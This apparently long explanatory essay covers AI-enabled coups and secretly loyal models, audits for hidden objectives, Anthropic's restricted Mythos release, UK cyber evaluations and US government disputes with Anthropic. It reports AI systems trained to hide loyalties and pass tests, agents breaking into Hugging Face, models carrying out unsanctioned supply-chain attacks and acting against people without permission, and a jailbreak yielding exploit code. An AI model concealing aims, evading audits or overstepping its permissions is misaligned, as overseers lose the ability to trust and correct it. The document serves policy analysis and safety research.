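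He then tells this workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so a system trained only to obey the law might comply. The new models help build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the army buys weapons that the company's AI designed. The army tests them carefully, but the company's AI has had years to prepare them for such tests. The weapons seize the capital on the chief executive's order.

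Most of the work of making AIs secretly loyal happens long before the army has any reason to investigate, and it needs very little human help. Relying on AIs for the work gives defenders a chance to detect it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, points out that the plotter would have to tell the AIs doing the research what to do, probably in plain language. A company that recorded those instructions and had people review them could catch the plot without understanding the model's inner workings. But the reviewers would also need access to the chief executive's instructions, and he must not be able to turn off the recording.

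### A president with an obedient army

A government can end up with an AI workforce loyal to a few people without any secrecy. In one scenario, tensions rise with a rival power, and the army rushes to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The president insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to rely on them to obey his orders. Critics warn that he could use them for a coup. Under pressure to deliver quickly, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which comes first if the two conflict.

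At first little changes. Then a large protest forms and the president sends robots to clear it, an order human soldiers might have refused. He ignores a court ruling and nobody can make him comply, so by this point the scenario is a case of override. When officials object, he replaces them with AI systems and has one or two arrested. Davidson thinks the president would use no more force than necessary, because he would still benefit from looking legitimate.

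A president could build a robot army loyal to himself without secrecy or better AI than anyone else has. Davidson thinks the American constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but he isn't confident that its text rules out a robot army loyal to one person. Audits for hidden loyalties would find nothing if the loyalty is open. Only deciding in advance what the robots will refuse to do, and who can stop them, would help.

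Davidson thinks the risk is highest in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, whose leaders have completed at least half of these steps. Forethought designed its remedies for democracies, and Davidson says he sometimes feels hopeless about autocracies.

### Rules that the systems themselves would follow

Forethought argues that AI systems should refuse to break the law, to help anyone get around a developer's security, or to insert secret loyalties. Developers would write these rules into the model's specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave and guides its training. Governments would accept matching limits in their contracts. Large military operations would need approval from several officials, and perhaps a court could veto them, so no single person would command enough military AI for a coup. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert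 independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

A company's specification describes how it intends its AI models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. OpenAI's says its models should never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and Anthropic's says Claude should not favour the company's interests when deciding how to help. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, quote both rules and conclude that some AI systems play down controversies about their makers.

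Interpretation is a problem here, as it was for Cotra's law-abiding AI. If the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the author can hide intentions that no other reader would find in the text. If they defer to a committee or a court, its members could use them to take power. Courts can't do this today, because an army would ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to be the government. If the systems interpret the text for themselves, someone will find a loophole. Forethought doesn't choose between these options, but recommends testing the rules against a very large number of unlikely cases, including absurd ones, and keeping the wording that fails least often.

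Testing should catch badly written rules, but it can't settle a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts both claim the law is on their side. For that situation, Forethought's most useful suggestion may be its tentative proposal that autonomous weapons never fire on their own country's citizens and that human soldiers deal with any human uprising. A robot could follow this rule without knowing who the lawful president was. The rule would still be hard to apply in some cases, such as foreign troops out of uniform, and armies would resist a limit on weapons they had bought for emergencies.

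### Looking for a hidden aim

Rules don't help if a developer has trained a model to appear to follow them. Forethought therefore recommends alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. Researchers have tested how well these audits work by planting hidden behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to reveal it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised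 this to 58%. For the most difficult group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was about 22%.

In some ways, these figures overstate how well an audit would work in practice. The auditor knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether a model is hiding anything. The planted behaviours also came from narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that a company builds in from the start. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model that worked briefly on each case, and a government buying weapons could be far more thorough. Sheshadri and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

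More evidence doesn't always help either. One tool pushed models towards honesty by altering their internal activity, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. Models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

Secret loyalties may be much easier to find than aims a model acquired by accident, because auditors know roughly whom to suspect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 likely principals (people a model might secretly serve), mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes technical staff who could tamper with training. Auditors could test the model in realistic situations involving each person and check whether it treats them differently from other people. But in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that knowing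 the principal improved detection without making it reliable.

Forethought would therefore let auditors examine the model's internals, the training data, the code and the history of changes to it, as well as talk to the model. It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Buyers can use the fingerprint to check that they received the model the auditors examined, but it can't reveal a loyalty that was already there.

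### Who else gets the same tools

Cotra would require a company to sell every model it uses. Forethought would share each dangerous capability with a different group. AI that is good at political strategy would generally go to the public. Hacking tools would go first to defenders of critical systems. AI that can do AI research would go to employees and auditors, so that nobody could build in a loyalty the others couldn't detect. Several government bodies would oversee military research, and the overseers would include legislators from every major party.

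This avoids the main objection to Cotra's rule, which is that it would let anyone with a credit card buy weapons expertise. But someone has to draw up the lists. A president who can take names off them, or a chief executive who can delay an auditor's access by three months, keeps much of the advantage that sharing is supposed to remove.

Forethought also wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. It extends this advice to weapons companies, since three drone makers that design their products with the same model share a weak point. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, the approach works because a plotter is unlikely to have compromised every developer. If Claude has a hidden loyalty to someone, GPT and Gemini probably don't, and they can check its work. However, according to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull too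 far ahead for this to work.

Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed with 10% of an army's AI systems if the other 90% were trained to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. With three equal suppliers, one corrupt company would control about a third of the systems, so buying from several suppliers only helps if somebody can act against those systems. The hard-coded off-switch that Forethought proposes, controlled by people, would make this possible as long as the plotters didn't hold the switch.

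A leader who is already powerful could remove many of these protections. Forethought answers that most potential plotters are opportunists who would never begin without an easy chance. Changing a contract between a company and a government also requires both parties to agree, and employees can appeal to a company's board if it can overrule the chief executive. These arguments are reasonable for the early stages, but less convincing for a president who has spent years replacing the people who would object.

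### Would the plotters dare?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, hoped that plotters would be afraid of their own AI. A company that can hide a model's loyalty from auditors has shown that a model can hide its aims, so it should wonder whether the model is deceiving the company too. Even a one-in-twenty chance of letting an AI take over the world would be a bad bet for someone who already has a comfortable life.

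Davidson replied that the company could keep private tests for which it had never prepared the model, and that it would already have accepted most of the risk by selling the model to everyone else. He conceded that a coup would require the company to push its AI into the army faster than it otherwise would, and that a company worried about its own models might hesitate. Events since the interview have strengthened Filan's argument, above all the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But such worries would deter only cautious plotters. Forethought points out that a reckless plotter might succeed for a while with AI that only seemed loyal, until the AI seized power.

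Staff or rivals might also expose a plot. Training leaves records, employees run their own tests, and someone who has kept a copy of the weights might discover the loyalty five years later with a better method. Davidson thinks that for most of an intelligence explosion, a chief executive who asked his own AI for advice might hear that he would probably get caught. He considers this risk the main reason a coup would be harder for a company than for a president.

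The slow pace of military purchasing is another obstacle for companies. An automated army would contain hundreds of different systems, and a plotter would have to secretly control enough of them while contractors reviewed the designs and counter-intelligence officers looked for Chinese tampering. Davidson says this may be impossible. But according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. These models advise people, who can still refuse. The danger Forethought describes begins when the systems can fight without people, and competition between states could make that happen sooner. Forethought also notes that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a small automated force might be enough.

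Many researchers worry more about AI systems taking power for themselves than about people using AI to seize it. Davidson also ranks AI-enabled coups second, but argues that an extra hour of work may do more good on coups because fewer people study them. Much of the work overlaps, since audits, records of internal use and strict security help against both risks.

Solving the alignment problem would greatly reduce the danger from AI itself, but it would also give a would-be dictator an army he could trust. Davidson doubts that solving it would make coups much more likely, because a president who wrongly believed his robots were loyal would attempt one anyway. He makes an exception for a world in which everyone knows the problem is unsolved. A careful president would then have good reason not to deploy the robots.

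### Losing influence without a plot

These remedies all target people who want power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody seeks power. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to people, even if each decision to automate were sensible.

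Suppose, for example, that a government gets most of its income from taxing wages. As companies replace employees with AI, wage taxes bring in less, and the finance ministry makes up the difference by taxing AI companies. After twenty years, most of the budget comes from a few data centres, so the ministry has a strong reason to please the companies that run them and less reason to worry about schools. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on income from oil or minerals become less accountable to their citizens.

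The AI systems in this story have no hidden loyalty for an auditor to find. They obey the law, several companies supply them, and elections take place on time. Buying from more suppliers might speed up the change by making AI cheaper. Voters could still reverse it by taxing or limiting automation, but they would have to act while the government still needed their money and their work. Strikes would no longer work against a later president who did want to stay in office forever.

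## Claude Mythos Preview and the company's choice of who may use it

Forethought's idea of giving hacking tools first to the defenders of critical systems has had one large trial in practice. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Instead it launched Project Glasswing to let organisations it chose use the model to find and repair flaws in their software.

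### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

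Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because, in a few weeks of internal use, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic has a stake in these claims, but the maintainers of these programs patched the flaws, so outsiders can check the examples. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which will let it prove later that it knew of a flaw without describing the flaw now.

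The April announcement gives little detail on how Anthropic chose who could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, gives more. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A grid operator in a country of six million people would rank low by the number of people affected, even if an attack there were just as deadly for those it hit.

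Some governments heard about Mythos before the public did, but that didn't give them access to it. Anthropic was already in discussions with American officials when it announced the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had been in contact with the company for some weeks, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had not been able to test the model. The Treasury and other American agencies were reportedly seeking access in April, according to *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission*, which also relays a Bloomberg report that the Treasury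 secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had briefed Wall Street executives about the model.

### What the British tests found

Britain was the exception in Europe. Its AI Security Institute tested the model and published the results within a week of the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

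The institute also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that runs from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

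A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The earlier version of Mythos had also finished it in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts, a gap as wide as 3 against 6 would turn up more than a third of the time even if both versions had the same chance of success. However, no model had finished Cooling Tower before, which also suggests that the newer version is more capable.

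The simulated networks were also easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

By June some people thought the alarm had been excessive, and Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) says that early fears of Mythos enabling attacks "now seem overstated". That is hard to judge from the first two months, because only organisations that Anthropic had vetted were using the model. One would expect few attacks in that period whether the restriction had worked or the danger had never been great.

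### How long the advantage lasted

Within about a month, OpenAI had a model that matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. By then Anthropic had a stronger version. The results don't show when either company first had its model in-house, so the gap between their private systems may have been longer or shorter than that.

The more important date is when anyone can get the same ability. That depends on open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can remove the safeguards, and the maker can't take the model back. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far these models trail. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the strongest open-weight model at the time of testing, did about as well as the best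 closed models from four months earlier. In a second test, on simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives this comparison less weight because it has few such networks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Adding four to seven months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November 2026. But the institute warns against this extrapolation, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps and the measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete had been doubling about every 4.7 months, and both models were well above that trend. Open-weight models that kept to the old pace would need longer to catch up.

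Results for the next strong open-weight model were consistent with a longer wait. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The tests came three and a half months after the Mythos announcement, so even a four-month lag would not yet have run out. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. Together, the two sources suggest that Anthropic's advantage over the general public would last between four and fourteen months, while its advantage over OpenAI lasted about one month.

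In late October, a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and noted reports that emergency responders were strained. This is weak evidence that attackers had caught up. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw and reported it, and a programme that pays defenders to search for flaws will also produce many disclosures.

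When open-weight models catch up, attacks may be very cheap. The institute paid about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated that an attempt of the same length would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At that price, an attacker, who needs only one success, could make a hundred attempts for about $120.

Meanwhile, organisations in the programme kept getting newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the version offered in November scored 76.3% on a test of hacking scenarios, compared with 61.7% for its predecessor. Each model is exclusive for only a short time, but partners whose access is renewed stay ahead of the public for as long as the programme runs.

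### Patching first

The argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders a head start. If they use the new model to search their software, fix the flaws they find and get users to install the fixes, an attacker who later gets an equally capable model will find much less to exploit. If everyone gets the model on the same day, defenders have to fix every flaw before an attacker finds one.

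In about eight weeks, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, roughly 200 each. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Few organisations can repair 200 serious flaws in a couple of months without breaking something else, and a patch only protects the people who install it. If the partners' advantage over the public lasts only four months, many of the flaws may still be unpatched when it ends.

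Giving access to maintainers of widely used software makes the best use of the time available. A repair to the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, also protects organisations outside Glasswing, but it doesn't fix flaws in software that a hospital or a ministry wrote for itself. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access to the most advanced tools. In June, about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it.

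Restricting who may use a model is safer than releasing it to everyone with safeguards, because somebody may break the safeguards and because a company can withdraw access from a customer who abuses the model. On 2 June Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing hacking abilities at the level of Claude Mythos Preview's. The British institute's progress against the classifiers on Fable 5 supports this.

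CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, agrees that Anthropic's restraint gained time but argues that it works only until someone else builds a comparable model. It considers Anthropic's decision less important than whether such restraint can become the norm, since one company's caution has no effect on a competitor that publishes its weights.

### The view from outside the list

The objection is that a private company decided who could use the model to defend themselves, a problem that would remain even if every choice Anthropic made was sensible. Neither of Anthropic's announcements describes a way to contest a refusal. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called for agreement on disclosure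 rules and oversight.

Some of the choices also had commercial consequences. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, so competitors that Anthropic left out could not search customers' code with the strongest tool available. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Google trains rival models. These companies also run much of the software that others depend on, which would be an innocent reason to choose them. An outsider can't tell how much each consideration counted, and can't check the 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

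JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as having access to Mythos, but other US banks soon said they had it too. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos* reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, asked for all institutions to get access, to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse. A source told the agency behind that report that Anthropic planned to give European and British banks access within days or weeks, after checks.

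The European Commission had less success. It spent weeks asking for access, and in May a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, admitted that it had made no progress, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. Until then the Commission could not compel Anthropic to grant access, so a refusal after August would have been much more serious.

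The Commission also had an alternative, because OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to its AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with security briefings. Anthropic's refusal therefore harmed Europe less than it might have, since a competitor had a model of similar strength within weeks and a reason to share it. Cotra expects this protection to disappear if one company gets far ahead.

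Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May, and on 1 June Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, a Lithuanian newspaper report, said the terms were still open, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. That question matters for any government that uses such a tool, because Anthropic now keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. An agency that searches its own systems for weaknesses could be giving a foreign company a record of them.

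In June a US export order restricted the Mythos models and suspended Claude Fable 5. ENISA was cut off, but Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept their access to the preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The Commission said on 1 July that ENISA's invitation to the programme had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), so ENISA had probably never used the model. By then the US government had allowed more than 100 "trusted" American organisations to have the successor model, Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

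Anthropic's choices about foreign users had thus lasted about ten weeks before its own government replaced them. *Anthropic Mythos Model*, an account on the trade website TeckNexus, says the White House was already controlling access outside the United States and that the Commission needed American permission. If so, Anthropic was less free to grant Europe access than its critics assumed. For the people left out, a foreign government's decision is no easier to appeal than a foreign company's, although American voters and courts have some power over the government.

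### OpenAI's narrower restriction

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reserved only its full cyber functions for a small group of testers. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public even for uses unrelated to security, such as writing ordinary software. Ordinary customers lose much less under OpenAI's approach, but it leaves only one safeguard between the public and the dangerous abilities. Anthropic had accepted the same risk in June when it put Fable 5 on sale.

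Anthropic had named eleven of its partners, but OpenAI wouldn't identify its testers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had favoured particular countries or business partners. They also have little basis for comparing what the two companies held back. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 include a 61% score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on the test where Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, but the two developers' models were tested on different tasks.

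Anthropic has since moved from invitations to applications. On 6 October it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, with three levels of access for which security teams can apply, and moved the Glasswing partners to the "Specialized Access" level. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the preview's price. More organisations can now get access, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

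Vetting customers guards against people who would misuse a model, but it helps less when the model itself does something its users didn't ask for. The AI Security Institute found in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that others would install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Few users could be better qualified for access than the institute, a government body that tests AI, yet it has also had to investigate its own testing. During a routine evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, and Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack.

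## The US government's confrontations with Anthropic

The June export order was the US government's second attempt in 2026 to overrule Anthropic. The first was over what the armed forces could do with Claude. Anthropic did not have a runaway lead during either dispute, so neither settles what would happen with a company like the one in Cotra's argument. But both are good evidence of which powers a government already has and what officials use them for.

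### The uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and in February 2026 it was the only AI company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *As Pentagon-Anthropic feud risks boiling over, military says it's made compromises*. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still ruled out two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion, lists them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept that wording, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

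By then the two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide the limits. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CBS News that law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. He offered to acknowledge those rules in writing and invited Anthropic to join the military's AI ethics board. But he wouldn't promise a company in writing that the military would hold back, saying the military had to prepare for what China might do. Anthropic replied that the new wording would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. The department can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, and its lawyers can reinterpret a surveillance law, but it can't change a contract unless the company agrees.

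Michael had a good argument, though. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. Voters can remove the government that commands the military, but they can't vote on Anthropic's terms of service. A company that could decide which lawful military operations go ahead would already have a little of the power that Cotra fears.

### One blacklisting, two court rulings

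On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later his department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in their work for the department. No American company had received this label before, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

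The department relied on two laws whose differences decided the court cases. Section 3252 of the military code covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under section 3252. She found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she also wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government.

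On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. He noted that the restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. In his view, the department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded the company over a contract term, not its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress had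 meant to stop foreign saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

The majority's reading could apply to every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. It also hinders Forethought's proposal to write limits on military AI into government contracts. Under this ruling, a department that dislikes a limit can treat the refusals as a security risk and exclude the company that insists on them. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the government has also proposed contract terms giving it free use of any AI it buys.

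In mid-October the designation under the 2018 law was still in force and a permanent injunction blocked the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

The department has been less strict in practice. In mid-July the Air Force told its biggest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month they learned they could disregard the instruction for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's products throughout. Senior officials there argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. Cotra expects governments to come to depend on whichever company has the best AI. This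 is a mild case because OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks, so switching would have been inconvenient but possible.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show new frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. Taking part was voluntary, and the order ruled out mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners.

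At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model in any country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

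Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of asking questions that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used one to make Fable find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

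The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

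Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, while the government published no evidence for its own view. If Anthropic is right, the order did not deny China's armed forces anything in Amazon's report. Officials still had reason to worry that Amazon's method might lead to something worse, since the British institute had made progress against Fable's classifiers and Anthropic itself expects somebody to find a general way around them eventually. It was less reasonable to order a recall without showing Anthropic the evidence.

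### Whether a chat with Fable is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public notice. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

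Neither power fits the order well. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked authority over it. The second power concerns listed countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

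The government's best reply is that a model can be distilled without access to its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this makes access an export. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in America as an export.

The order had a firmer basis where it covered Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as exporting it. Rozenshtein pointed out that this part of the order could have shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

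Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had skipped a legally required review and what evidence he had acted on. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that such letters need no formal approval from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the controls on 23 June, but they were no longer in effect a week later.

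### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let approved American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the 18-day-old controls on both models, and Fable was back on sale the next day.

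In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises to give government evaluators earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quickly report serious jailbreaks to officials, provide staff time and computing power for joint research with the government, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick's letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw for Reuters, extends the cooperation to future models. He kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

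The dispute began over a jailbreak in one product and ended with a standing arrangement covering everything Anthropic builds next. The executive order had described such cooperation as voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it while its best product was off the market. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, but after independent assessment and with protection against political favouritism, neither of which Anthropic received.

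OpenAI restricted its model without being sent a letter. On 26 June it said that it had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, but that it didn't think this kind of access process should become "the long-term default". The request is evidence that officials weren't simply persecuting Anthropic. It also shows that a polite request can achieve much more once a competitor has lost a product overnight. Kessler told Congress that developers who ignored the voluntary route now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

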